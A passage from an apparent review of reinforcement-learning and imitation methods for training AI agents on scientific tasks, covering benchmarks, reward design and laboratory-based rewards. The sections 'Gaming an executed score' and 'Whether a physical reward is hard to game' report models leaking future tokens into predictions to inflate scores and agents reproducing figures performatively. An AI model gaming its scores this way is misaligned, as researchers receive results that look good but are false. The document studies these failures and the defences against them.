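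The trained model failed on cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits and the solver must find an assignment that makes several equations true. No single equation reveals a digit, so a program has to guess, follow the consequences and backtrack when it reaches a contradiction. Patel's program solved 71% of these puzzles this way. Patel tried eleven ways of writing out the search, and with each the trained model solved between 1% and 7% of the puzzles.

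The model's arithmetic was correct on at least 97% of the lines that Patel checked, but the conclusions it drew from that arithmetic were correct on only 16–57%, depending on the type of line. In one case the model needed a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded on the same line that nothing matched and rejected the right candidate. It had learned the form of an elimination step without learning to base the conclusion on the evidence. This failure of inference shows that training on correct examples does not necessarily teach a model to infer correctly.

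To check whether the search caused the low success rate, Patel revealed the digits behind the symbols, which turned the same puzzles into direct calculations. Success rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing only half the digits raised it to about 5%. The test used just 42 puzzles, but the rise to 57% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning didn't help either, because the model almost never succeeded. Its average reward on the real puzzles was at most 0.004. At that rate, only about 3% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the model learns nothing from groups without one.

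Results were more encouraging on another of the nine tasks, in which the model had to find a rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. This also takes some searching. Explanations that Patel wrote by hand gave a success rate of about 5%. Training the model on its own successful attempts, as in expert iteration, raised its success rate from 52.6% to 67.8% over two rounds. Patel suggests that the hand-written explanations failed because their author already knew the answer and skipped the step where the solver finds it. The imitator in Ortega and colleagues' box example has a similar problem. The model's own attempts contain only steps it can carry out.

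This is good evidence that small models struggle to learn a search by imitation, but the paper's title is stronger than its results support. The winner of the same competition avoided the problem by having a model memorise 4,205 patterns with their possible solutions, then check those candidates against the other equations. The models also had to answer within 7,680 tokens, but that limit cannot fully explain the low accuracy, which persisted even when the model finished nearly all of its attempts. Still, judging by GPT-6.1 Sol's results on single questions in Openhagen Worlds, some current models have learned to search by other means.

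### Transfer between different kinds of task

The three held-out families in Openhagen Worlds are a small test of transfer. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a wider one in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, with ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, attempt most tasks 20 times each. They trained it first on its successful attempts, then to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over a worse one. Training on all ten kinds of task raised its average success rate by 47% relative to the original rate.

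In each transfer test, a model trained on nine kinds of task was tested on the tenth. In one task, the agent may play several slot machines 20 times in total and must then name the one with the best average payout. Training on the other nine tasks raised success on this one from 42.25% to 62.25%. The model had never seen a good strategy for slot machines, so this looks like a general improvement in gathering and using evidence. But there was almost no gain on Mastermind, a code-breaking game that depends heavily on combining clues from earlier guesses.

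Here too, some of the transfer may come from better formatting. Tajwar and colleagues counted an answer in the wrong format as a failure in every task that a program scored, including the slot machines and Mastermind. The trained model also needed fewer turns on average, which suggests that it chose better actions but could also result from making fewer invalid moves. Scoring the choices separately from the final answers, as in the medical interviews, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

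More recent work reports transfer to tasks that resemble the training less closely. *Witness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on computer-generated games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. The score of a 27-billion-parameter model rose from 2.1 to 5.4 on private games, and by an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests of discovery. The gains are real, but the starting point was very low. Even the best of 18 leading models completed only 24% of the private levels. According to *Witness*, leading models mainly have trouble working out the rules, while smaller ones also have trouble acting on known rules. Training could therefore raise a small model's score by improving its play without making it much better at discovery.

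*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) rules out another explanation, that models improve because training teaches them facts. Its models learned to answer questions by searching documents about fictional people and places, and became better at searching for real information. Facts about the fictional worlds could not have supplied the real answers, so the improvement must have come from skills such as breaking up a question, calling the search tool correctly and combining information from documents. Those skills are useful to a scientific agent, but the training never requires the agent to design an experiment, because the documents already contain the answers.

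## Training on real scientific data and research tasks

Developers have also turned real datasets, published studies and problems from scientists' own research into training tasks. This is a more direct approach than using fictional documents and simulated laboratories, which are cheap to make but useful only if what a model learns from them carries over to real research.

*Aviary* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train language models on scientific research tasks at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. The agents planned how to assemble pieces of DNA, answered questions by finding the right passage in the scientific literature, and proposed mutations to make proteins more stable. The researchers used expert iteration to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It could not solve the tasks at first, so they started it off with successful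 attempts that it had not produced itself. With a majority vote over several of its answers, the trained model did better than human experts and the leading models of the time on the DNA and literature questions. Each question already had a known answer, so the model had learned to use scientific tools rather than to find anything new.

Later projects have made the tasks longer and less tightly specified. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained to reproduce research, and treats replication as the first stage of a curriculum leading towards original work. Some developers now include scientific tasks in the training of general models. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on both ordinary agent tasks and scientific workflows whose outcomes a program could check. The model ranks first mostly on benchmarks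 of office work, legal work and machine-learning engineering, so these results are weak evidence about its ability to make scientific discoveries.

### From a dataset to a training task

Public datasets do not come with research questions or a way to mark answers. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDisco, a system that adds both. A language model fills in a template to make a hypothesis that suits the data. SciDisco then runs a reference analysis and keeps the task only if the analysis works and gives findings that a program can check. This produced 1,686 tasks from sources such as economic statistics, protein databases and US flu records.

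In one of the flu tasks, the agent has to determine whether the number of cases in one age group helps predict the total number a week later. The task has a hidden graph of ten steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. The agent should first load the data, summarise them, pair each week with the week before, and fit a model. The other six steps can then follow in any order, and include checking whether the model's errors still contain a pattern, estimating the uncertainty of the effect, and trying other methods to see whether the conclusion holds.

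The agent sees the question and the data but not the graph. It writes code one turn at a time, and the verifier accepts a turn only if it completes exactly one new step whose prerequisites are already done. Other turns earn no reward. The verifier also derives the important values from the analysis itself, so an agent can't earn a reward by printing a plausible number.

An untrained model would rarely satisfy such a strict verifier, so Xu and colleagues used a program that knew each graph to generate demonstrations. The program chose and ran code for every step. The researchers kept 5,620 demonstrations in which the verifier had accepted every step, and trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

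### A reward for every turn

Ordinary group-relative optimisation gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not the turn helped. SciDisco instead compares the attempts turn by turn. If a task has *N* required steps, each accepted turn earns 1/(*N* + 1), where the extra 1 is for the final submission, and every other turn earns 0. A turn's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward at that turn.

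If a task has four required steps and a submission, each accepted turn earns 0.2. Suppose the model makes four attempts and the verifier accepts the third turn in two of them. The average reward for that turn is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1, so the two accepted turns have an advantage of +0.1 and the other two have −0.1. Training then makes the text of the accepted turns more likely and that of the others less likely, regardless of how the attempts end.

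The formula counts attempts that have already ended as zeros, so if three attempts are over and the fourth completes a step at turn seven, the average is 0.05 and the advantage is +0.15. The late step gets more credit than it would have if it had been completed on time and another attempt had succeeded at the same turn. The formula also leaves out what a turn makes possible later. If an agent spends its third turn investigating a strange pattern in the data, and this isn't a step in the graph, the turn gets no reward and has an advantage of −0.1 in the example above, even if it saves the rest of the analysis. Kriz and colleagues found a similar problem in their diagnosis game, where a reward based on only one step ahead discouraged preparatory tests.

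The table shows how the trained model, SciDisco-14B, scored on three outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | SciDisco-14B | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (hypotheses from scientific datasets) | 20.0 | 35.2 | 34.7 (Intern-S1-Pro) |
| DataSciBench (data-science workflows) | 32.4 | 56.2 | 67.6 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| DABStep (analysis of business data) | 12.4 | 17.8 | 38.9 (DeepAnalyze-8B) |

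The model improved on all three benchmarks, and an audit found none of their files in the training data. Its lead on DiscoveryBench is too small to mean much, particularly since another language model judged the answers. The proprietary models in the comparison also date from 2025 or earlier. The gain over the original Qwen3-14B is large, but it is much smaller on business data, which suggests that the training helps most with analyses like those it covered.

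On DataSciBench, Xu and colleagues also measured what each stage of training added. Imitating the demonstrations raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.8%, about 60% of the total gain. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 49.5%, while adding the turn-by-turn version instead raised it to 56.3%. This is fairly good evidence for the new reward, but the turn-by-turn version changes two things at once. It rewards progress instead of the outcome, and it assigns credit to particular turns instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. A third version that rewarded each whole attempt for its total progress would have shown which change mattered. The experiment also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed on DiscoveryBench, the benchmark closest to scientific inquiry.

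### Inquiry or a checklist

SciDisco's graph is complete before the agent starts work, and no result can change the required steps. The design is fixed in this respect, even though the agent receives each result before choosing its next action.

The published trace of the flu task shows why this matters. When the agent checked the model's errors for a remaining pattern, the test gave a p-value of 0, and the errors had a correlation of 0.961 from one week to the next. A statistician would normally conclude that the model had missed much of the structure in the data, and would try a better model before trusting its other results. The agent moved on to the next check. It introduced turn after turn with nearly the same remark about checking "the relevant diagnostic evidence", and the verifier accepted them all. The agent did later reach the same verdict with three alternative methods, which is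 some reassurance. But it was rewarded for running the check, and would have received the same reward if the model had passed.

The demonstrations may encourage this. The program that wrote them had access to the graph, much as the expert in Ortega and colleagues' example knew which box held the prize. The imitator therefore learns that a certain step comes next without learning why. This does little harm when the type of data makes the standard steps obvious, but it is a bigger problem when the right next step depends on the result of the last one.

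Learning a checklist is still useful because it gets a model into the habit of checking its assumptions, and many of the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied left hypotheses untested. Ten experts in the relevant fields reviewed the kinds of step that SciDisco requires, but not the model's work. The model also scored higher on DiscoveryBench, which doesn't use these graphs, so it learned more than how to satisfy one verifier. To teach revision as well, the graph would need branches. For example, a failed check could make fitting a different model a required step, so that an agent would have to read its result to know which step would be rewarded next. Xu and colleagues describe accepted progress as a proxy for scientific quality.

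### Research problems from physicists

*Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes how the company BenchFlow used reinforcement learning to train a much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on tasks that physicists wrote. GLM-5.3-Flash is an open model with 320 billion parameters. The table compares the original and trained models on five benchmarks. For most of them, BenchFlow took the original model's score from another organisation, often the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

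| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | How the conditions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (whole research projects) | 1.5 | 7.1 | Artificial Analysis's score before; three times the nominal time limit after |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks in many sciences) | 4.8 | 10.0 | Different scaffold; 8 hours before, 24 after |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computer work) | 35.8 | 37.9 | Original model ran at reasoning effort "none" |
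| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6 | 56.1 | Artificial Analysis's score before |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5 | 89.8 | Same set-up |

The scores are not strong enough to show that research environments written by experts are an effective way to train scientific agents, as BenchFlow concludes. Only the GPQA Diamond comparison used the same set-up for the trained and original models, and the difference there is negligible. On FrontierPhysics, the trained model solved 4 of 56 tasks, about three more than the original, which could be luck. The trained model also had more time, which may have helped, as a higher limit on reasoning helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Openhagen Worlds.

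The best evidence of transfer is a task-by-task comparison on Terminal-Bench-Science, for which BenchFlow ran both models itself. The trained model solved six tasks that the original did not, five of them outside physics. The net gain is smaller if the original model solved any tasks that the trained model did not.

BenchFlow's staff finished the training tasks before FrontierPhysics or either Terminal-Bench benchmark was released, so the model can't have memorised those tests from their published versions. But FrontierPhysics is BenchFlow's own benchmark, and its tasks may resemble the training tasks in style. 42 physicists made the FrontierPhysics tasks from their own research, and each task requires an agent to review the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper (*FrontierPhysics*, 2026). The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 33.3%. People who read the traces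 of leading agents found that the agents' main weaknesses were a lack of rigour and expert intuition, not gaps in knowledge or mistakes in execution. Better scores after training on such tasks could come from more reliable execution, so they don't show whether an agent's judgment also improved.

The evidence for Faraday has similar gaps. An AI judge preferred its work to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 19 of 20 tasks, but the researchers had not validated the judge on tasks of that kind. They trained Faraday only on short tasks with little computing power, then tested it on eight larger ones. It did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on five of them, but if the two were equally good, Faraday would still have a 36% chance of winning at least five.

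### Better averages, but no better best ideas

A research task can also reward an idea by how well it works in practice. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. They applied it to two AI research problems: improving the reinforcement learning of a small mathematics model within a fixed time, and training a small language model faster.

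They first tried an evolutionary search inspired by AlphaEvolve, with the model's weights fixed. On the mathematics problem, search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other problem, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Search with GPT-5 found better ideas than best-of-N with the same number of attempts, up to 240 each.

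Si and colleagues then used the same scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. The same happened on the other problem.

Even the rise in the average may not mean that the ideas got better. An idea that failed to run scored 0, so the model could raise its average by proposing ideas that were easier to program. If every idea that ran had only matched the original 48.0%, the average would still have risen from 25.3% to 34.3% as the share that ran went from 53% to 71%. The model did move towards simple ideas. At the start of training on the language-model problem, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of two standard changes, and by the end 119 were. It also reasoned for less time before answering, probably because the ideas it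 had thought about longest failed to run most often.

This weakness is expected of an algorithm that raises the average reward, and TTT-Discover's reward was meant to avoid it. TTT-Discover also let the model build on earlier solutions, and updating its weights hardly helped without this. Si and colleagues briefly tried adding earlier ideas to the prompt and penalising ideas that were too similar, but saw no clear gains and stopped early. Their result is therefore good evidence against the standard method but much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

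The form of the reward may matter as much as the algorithm. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes particle-physics tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 that rise with a physical measure, such as the significance of a discovery. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, this distinguishes an excellent analysis from an adequate one. But most of these rewards level off at high values, and a program that crashes scores 0. Both features could push a model towards safe choices, and the zero score for crashes seems to have done so with Qwen3-30B.

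### Gaming an executed score

An experiment produces a real measurement, but an agent can sometimes improve that measurement without solving the problem. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the language model's attention mechanism, the part that determines which words it can use, so that information about later words leaked into its predictions. The score improved because the language model could already see the word it was supposed to predict, but the program would have been useless for generating text, where the next word doesn't exist yet.

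The researchers fixed this by writing their own test procedure, which reveals the text one token at a time. On the mathematics problem, they also kept the scoring code in a file that the system could not change. These precautions are sensible, but people had to notice the leak first. An evaluator can't easily block a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and the more attempts a system makes during training, the more likely it is to find one.

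An agent replicating research can also produce a figure that looks right without doing the work behind it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* reports that leading agents sometimes reproduced figures "performatively", and that Faraday more often did the task as intended. The paper leaves open whether training on open-ended tasks can reduce such behaviour at scale. Lorup's experience suggests that training can also encourage shortcuts, since training on correct answers led the 9B model to skip experiments it should have run.

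### Written lessons and retrained models

An agent can also learn from experience without any change to its model, by keeping notes on what worked. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unmodified DeepSeek-V4-Flash three sets of written instructions, or skills, for proposing hypotheses, designing tests and writing the code. After each round, an agent revises the instructions based on the results, and the system keeps a revision only if the score improves. The tasks include predicting which headlines attract readers and which posts people share. The researchers set aside half of the tasks for the final test.

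On the held-out tasks, the system proposed 65% of the reference hypotheses with learned skills and 41% without any skills. It proposed 58% with instructions that a language model had written without any experience of the tasks, and the results with learned skills varied a lot over three runs, so it is uncertain how much experience helped in proposing hypotheses. The success rate for testing hypotheses was 66% with learned skills and 56% without. The rate was also about 56% when the agent that wrote the skills could see the earlier plans and code but not the results. This suggests that the skills helped with testing only when the agent writing them could see the results.

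A test counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result for a hypothesis already known to be true. The measure included no false hypotheses, so an agent that learned to get significant results for every hypothesis would get a perfect score. Popper, the method that tries to refute hypotheses, had the lowest success rate, 42%, which may partly reflect stricter tests.

*DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2026) changes both the workflow and the model. Its agents study medical and biological data, propose hypotheses with plans for testing them, and revise each other's proposals. AI critics compare the proposals, and the system identifies which actions contributed to the good ones and trains Qwen3.8-27B to repeat them. Separately, the system looks for recurring failures, tries changes to the workflow while keeping the model fixed, and keeps the changes that improve results on development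 tasks.

After two rounds, the average quality of the proposals, as scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, had risen from 4.86 to 5.39. The proposals became much easier to test, with the falsifiability score rising from 4.00 to 6.20, but the scores for importance fell from 6.48 to 6.04 and for novelty from 4.87 to 4.58. The agents also started over with a new question in only 5.0% of episodes, down from 21.7%. As with Qwen3-30B, training seems to have made the system more dependable but less exploratory, though the narrowing was much milder here.

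Human reviewers with biomedical training judged that 41% of the trained model's revisions improved a proposal and 12% made it worse, compared with 31% and 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained model's average gain per revision was only 0.07 on a four-point scale. The reviewers also rated its proposals below those of GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, on fit to the data and on alternative explanations, although the automated judge had found large improvements in similar qualities.

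Zhong and colleagues also report that 6.3% of the system's hypotheses had a concrete link to research published later, compared with 2.3% for Claude. Much of this difference arose because the search for related papers used only the beginning of each proposal, and Claude's proposals were very long. Among the proposals that passed the search, about 20% had such a link for both the system and Claude.

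Qian's and Zhong's teams used different tasks and measures, so their scores can't show whether it is better to write lessons down or to retrain the model. Written lessons are practical because people can read and correct them, and because they work with models whose weights are private. Retraining could change habits that a model keeps in spite of its instructions, but it needs more data. DiscoveryRSI collected 15,792 records of agents' work and found 2,397 suitable for training.

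The two systems also learn from different evidence. HypoForge revises its testing skills after running experiments, whereas DiscoveryRSI can reward a proposal that the critics like before anyone has carried out the research. A model trained on such rewards may become better at writing research plans without becoming better at learning from results. Researchers could separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the evidence by using the same completed experiments to write skills for one copy of a model and to retrain another, then testing both copies on new problems.

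## Training on laboratory measurements

In most of these projects, the reward came from a program, a stored dataset or another model. Periodic Labs wants it to come from new physical experiments. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution published, Fedus describes replacing the programs that grade mathematics and code with "a physical reward function".

The company's first laboratory makes materials from powders. In a training step there, the model might read about a target material, run simulations and write a recipe that specifies the powders, their amounts, the temperature and the heating time. Robots would carry out the recipe, and software would identify the compounds in the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. If the target made up 62% of the product by weight, the recipe could earn a reward of 0.62. The training algorithm would then compare the recipe with others for the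 same target and reinforce the better ones.

Cubuk chose powder synthesis partly because it is cheap and needs only simple robots, about as capable as an airport coffee robot. The reward could also be a measured property, such as a material's strength or the highest temperature at which it superconducts. The record for that temperature at normal pressure is about 135 kelvin, according to Cubuk.

### How long the experiments would take

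A training run that makes 1,000 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, needs 256,000 rewards. If every attempt needs its own experiment and the laboratory runs 100 a day, training takes 2,560 days, or about seven years. At the A-Lab's pace of 353 recipes in 17 days, it would take about 34 years.

The total depends a lot on the task and the field. Lorup's 16 updates on simulated laboratory work used only 3,072 attempts, which would take about a month at 100 a day. Small reactions in plates are much quicker to run in bulk than furnace syntheses, and Ginkgo tested 28,008 distinct mixtures in its campaign with GPT-5.

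More furnaces solve only part of the problem, because in the simplest form of reinforcement learning the model waits for a whole batch of rewards before each update. If a recipe takes two days from mixing to measurement, 1,000 updates take five and a half years however many furnaces there are.

Agarwal (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a talk about the methods used at Periodic Labs, recommends asynchronous training, in which the model keeps writing new attempts while others wait for their scores. But some of the attempts it learns from are then "stale", meaning that an older version of the model wrote them. The usual correction weights each piece of text by the current version's probability of writing it divided by the old version's. If the old version chose 900 °C 2% of the time and the current one chooses it 6% of the time, the weight is 3. This works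 poorly once the versions have become very different. An exact correction for a whole answer multiplies the ratios for all its tokens, so a ratio of just 1.01 per token gives a 1,000-token answer a weight of about 21,000.

Another problem with very large models is that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The mismatch is worse in models that send each token through only a few of their many parts. Periodic Labs records which parts handle each token during text generation and uses the same ones in training. Agarwal also leaves out the tokens with the largest mismatch, usually less than 0.02% of all tokens. These methods help keep training stable for models with over a trillion parameters, but Agarwal lists learning from very stale laboratory results as future work.

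### Simulators and stored results

A developer can run fewer experiments by letting a simulator score most recipes. If the laboratory tested only one recipe in 100, the run above would need 2,560 experiments, or less than a month's work. Fedus says that when a simulator turns out to be wrong, the company corrects it, because experiment is the final authority.

How well this works depends on the kind of error. If a simulator overrates every recipe for a target by the same amount, it does no harm, because the algorithm only compares recipes for that target with one another. But if it overrates one family of recipes, training will steer the model towards that family. Testing the recipes that the model currently favours is therefore better than testing a random sample, and the tests need to continue as its preferences change. Some errors are hard to correct because the simulator leaves out the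 relevant process. Calculations of a crystal's energy do not show how fast it forms, and slow reactions caused most of the A-Lab's remaining failures.

Another option is to train on experiments that already have results. The model can attempt the same question any number of times, and scoring each attempt costs almost nothing. However, untried recipes have no recorded results, so a model trained this way mostly practises predicting or interpreting results, or choosing from a fixed list of finished experiments, as in the replayed gene screens.

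According to 机器之心, Fedus says that old data are nearly useless without the hypothesis behind them and an account of how the experiment was done. Periodic Labs tried having its scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, but they disliked it. The company now collects voice recordings and notebook entries.

A model can learn from such records without any reward. Periodic Labs plans to do this through "mid-training", according to a profile from the research arm of an investment firm (Maini, 2026, *Periodic Labs*). Mid-training continues a model's original training on text, with laboratory and simulation data added. The data range from crystal structures to accounts of how a material was made.

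Training on the measurements themselves uses much more of the information from each experiment than training on a pass-or-fail reward. Each such reward carries at most one bit, so 256,000 of them carry at most 32 kilobytes. A diffraction pattern that identifies an unwanted compound is far more useful than a score of zero.

### A learned model as the judge

A neural network that predicts experimental results can also be used in place of laboratory experiments. The clearest example is rbio1, a model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025) built it by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to predict the effects of knocking down a gene, which means reducing its activity. A typical question is whether knocking down the gene AARS in a line of liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. The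 model reasons about the question and then answers yes or no.

In one version of the training, the language model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the experimental result and 0 if it did not. In another, the reward was the probability that a small neural network assigned to the answer. If the network gave an effect an 80% probability, "yes" received 0.8 and "no" received 0.2. In the main test of this approach, the network learned from experiments on three cell lines and predicted the results for a fourth.

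The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells* presents these graded rewards as a way to teach a model about uncertain questions. But the training algorithm removes much of the grading, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model answers a question "yes" twice and "no" twice. If the judge gives one answer a probability of 80%, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the judge gives it 51%, the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.01, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, so the model changes just as much. Small extra rewards for correct formatting and for mentioning the right genes weaken this effect when they differ between the answers. Leaving out the division, as Lorup did, would have preserved the differences in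 the judge's confidence.

Each model with a single judge trained for 100,000 steps and gave four answers to each question, so it received at least 400,000 rewards. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs. A laboratory running 100 experiments a day would have needed at least 11 years to test every answer separately, or nearly three years to run one experiment per step.

The table compares models on PerturbQA, a benchmark of knockdown experiments in four cell lines. SUMMER, the best earlier method, combines a language model with retrieved biological knowledge, and GEARS is a specialised prediction program. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on gene pairs with an effect and the accuracy on pairs without one.

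| Model | Real effects found (%) | False alarms among pairs with no effect (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 52.9 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| GEARS | 17.8 | 0.3 | 58.8 |
| SUMMER | 62.6 | 2.8 | 79.9 |
| rbio1 trained with the learned judge | 87.3 | 9.4 | 88.9 |
| rbio1 trained on experimental results | 87.2 | 5.7 | 90.7 |

Both rbio1 rows use a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, which raised balanced accuracy by two to three points.

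The model trained with the judge found as many real effects as the one trained on experiments, but it raised more false alarms. The published scores imply that about 14% of the gene pairs have an effect. In 1,000 questions, each model would therefore find about 122 of 140 effects, but the judge-trained model would raise about 81 false alarms and the other about 49. SUMMER would find 88 effects and raise 24 false alarms. Istrate and colleagues argue that missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable if a follow-up experiment is cheap.

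When the judge was trained without data from the test cell line, a language model trained with it did about as well as one trained directly on experiments from the other three lines. This is good evidence that a learned judge can pass on most of the information in stored results, but not that it can replace new experiments, since the judge was itself trained on experimental data. The main comparison leaves out the judge's own answers, so it is unclear whether the language model learned anything beyond what the judge had learned.

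Combining the two kinds of reward looks more promising. Istrate and colleagues also trained models on a fifth of the data and compared their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses effects or raises false alarms. The score was 0.642 with the judge alone, 0.639 with experimental results alone and 0.716 with a random mixture. The judge and the experiments covered different questions, so some of the gain may have come from training on more questions. Rewards based on the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, helped when they came before the experimental results and hurt when they came after. A developer with few experiments might therefore do best to start with rough, easily obtained rewards and save the experimental results for last.

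The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also reports that training on a different task improved predictions about knockdowns. In that task, rbio1 learned which genes tend to be active together, with rewards based on TranscriptFormer, a larger model of cells. This transfer is interesting because patterns of joint activity come from observation, while a knockdown is an intervention. But rbio1 is trained only to predict the results of experiments that other people chose, not to choose experiments or revise a hypothesis after seeing the result.

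### What Periodic Labs has trained

机器之心 reports that Periodic Labs released its first model, Periodic Neon, in mid-September 2026. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. The company says Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark it built itself, but nobody else has reported this result. 机器之心 does not give either model's score, so the size of the claimed lead is unclear.

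A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms. These angles appear as peaks in a pattern that ICDD's *What is Powder Diffraction?* (2025) compares to a fingerprint. Identifying one pure compound can be as simple as finding the matching pattern in a database, such as the one ICDD maintains. The product of a failed synthesis is harder to identify because it may contain several compounds with overlapping peaks, perhaps including one that is not in the database. Grains that lie mostly in the same direction can also make some peaks misleadingly strong.

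Agarwal says identifying compounds from these patterns is a good first task because it is a bottleneck and "(weakly) verifiable". A program can calculate the pattern a proposed mixture would produce and compare it with the measured one. It can also reject any compound containing an element missing from the starting powders. The check is weak because different mixtures may fit a pattern about equally well, and an expert's answer may be wrong.

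The task also largely avoids the problem of scarce rewards, since a model can practise on the same pattern many times without anyone heating another sample. The company needed the help, as its scientists said soon after the first small laboratory opened that they had more data than they could understand, according to 机器之心.

Agarwal says that reinforcement learning at Periodic Labs increased the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. In *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, training made a model more reliable without increasing that chance. If the improvement at Periodic Labs holds up, the training is expanding what the model can do as well as making it more consistent.

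Neon's training covers only one step of the scientific cycle, the interpretation of results. This step matters because an agent that misreads its product will choose the next experiment for the wrong reason. But a model can become very good at it without learning to propose hypotheses, design experiments or drop an idea that has failed. No published result appears to cover the whole cycle, in which a model's own experiments provide the rewards and the trained model then does better on new materials. In June 2026, Maini attributed the company's rising valuation to early commercial success rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning for language models in biology as being in its early stages.

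### Whether a physical reward is hard to game

Cubuk argues that a reward based on measured properties is "hard to hack", unlike the rewards in other kinds of training. This is partly right, because a model can't make a metal tougher by writing persuasively, or change the laws of physics as it might edit a scoring program. But an instrument and some software produce the reward from a sample, and training can exploit a flaw anywhere in that process. This can happen without the model intending it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

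Random measurement error is the least worrying flaw if the algorithm maximises the average reward. High and low readings cancel out over many attempts, so the error mainly slows learning down. It is more serious for an algorithm designed to find exceptional results, like TTT-Discover, which raises the average of e^(β*R*). Suppose two recipes both have a true yield of 0.5, but their measurements have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. If the errors are normally distributed and β is 10, the average of e^(10*R*) is about 6.5 times as high for the noisier recipe, so training would favour it even though neither recipe is better.

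Systematic errors can mislead any algorithm. ICDD notes that diffraction gives consistent results only with controlled sample preparation and calibration. In a test for superconductivity, a faulty contact can make the voltage read zero, as it would in a superconductor. Maini mentions that researchers have had to retract claims of superconductivity near room temperature. A second test based on a different effect, such as the expulsion of a magnetic field, would catch many such errors.

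Misidentified products are probably a bigger problem for powder synthesis. The dispute over the A-Lab's compounds showed that automated analysis can report a success that experts cannot confirm. Suppose one family of recipes really makes the target 20% of the time, while another never does but makes a compound that the software mistakes for the target 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning would move the model towards the second family, and repeating the measurements would not help. If a model like Neon supplied the rewards for a model that writes recipes, the recipe-writing model could learn to make whatever products the reward model misidentifies.

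The reward can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A model rewarded for strength alone may propose materials that are too expensive or too brittle to use. A model rewarded for purity can score well by making easy compounds that chemists already know, if it can choose its own targets. If the target cannot form at all, as may be true of La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every recipe scores zero, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

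A measured superconducting temperature is therefore harder to game than an automated identification of a compound, and both are harder to game than a language model's opinion. Developers can make any of the three more reliable by keeping the scoring software out of the agent's control, as Si and colleagues did, and by having people re-examine the highest-scoring samples with another instrument. These checks take laboratory time, so they make rewards even scarcer.

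### Slow and partial feedback in biology

In an August 2026 review of AI in biomedical research, Zitnik describes experimental feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories have confirmed some findings produced by AI systems, but Zitnik says the evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

When feedback is sparse, most of an agent's decisions receive no score. Delay makes it harder to tell which decision led to a result, since a biomedical project may run for months and the result may depend on choices made at the beginning. The agent must also remember why it made those choices, or it may not know which hypothesis the result supports.

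Noise can make the better of two methods for designing experiments look worse. Suppose one method succeeds 40% of the time and the other 30%, and a laboratory tries each once. There is a 28% chance that only the better method succeeds and an 18% chance that only the worse one does. Otherwise they tie. So when the results differ, the worse method looks better about 39% of the time. A model can still learn from such comparisons, but it needs hundreds of them to detect a difference of this size reliably. Running that many is easy in simulation but very expensive when each comparison requires two experiments on living cells.

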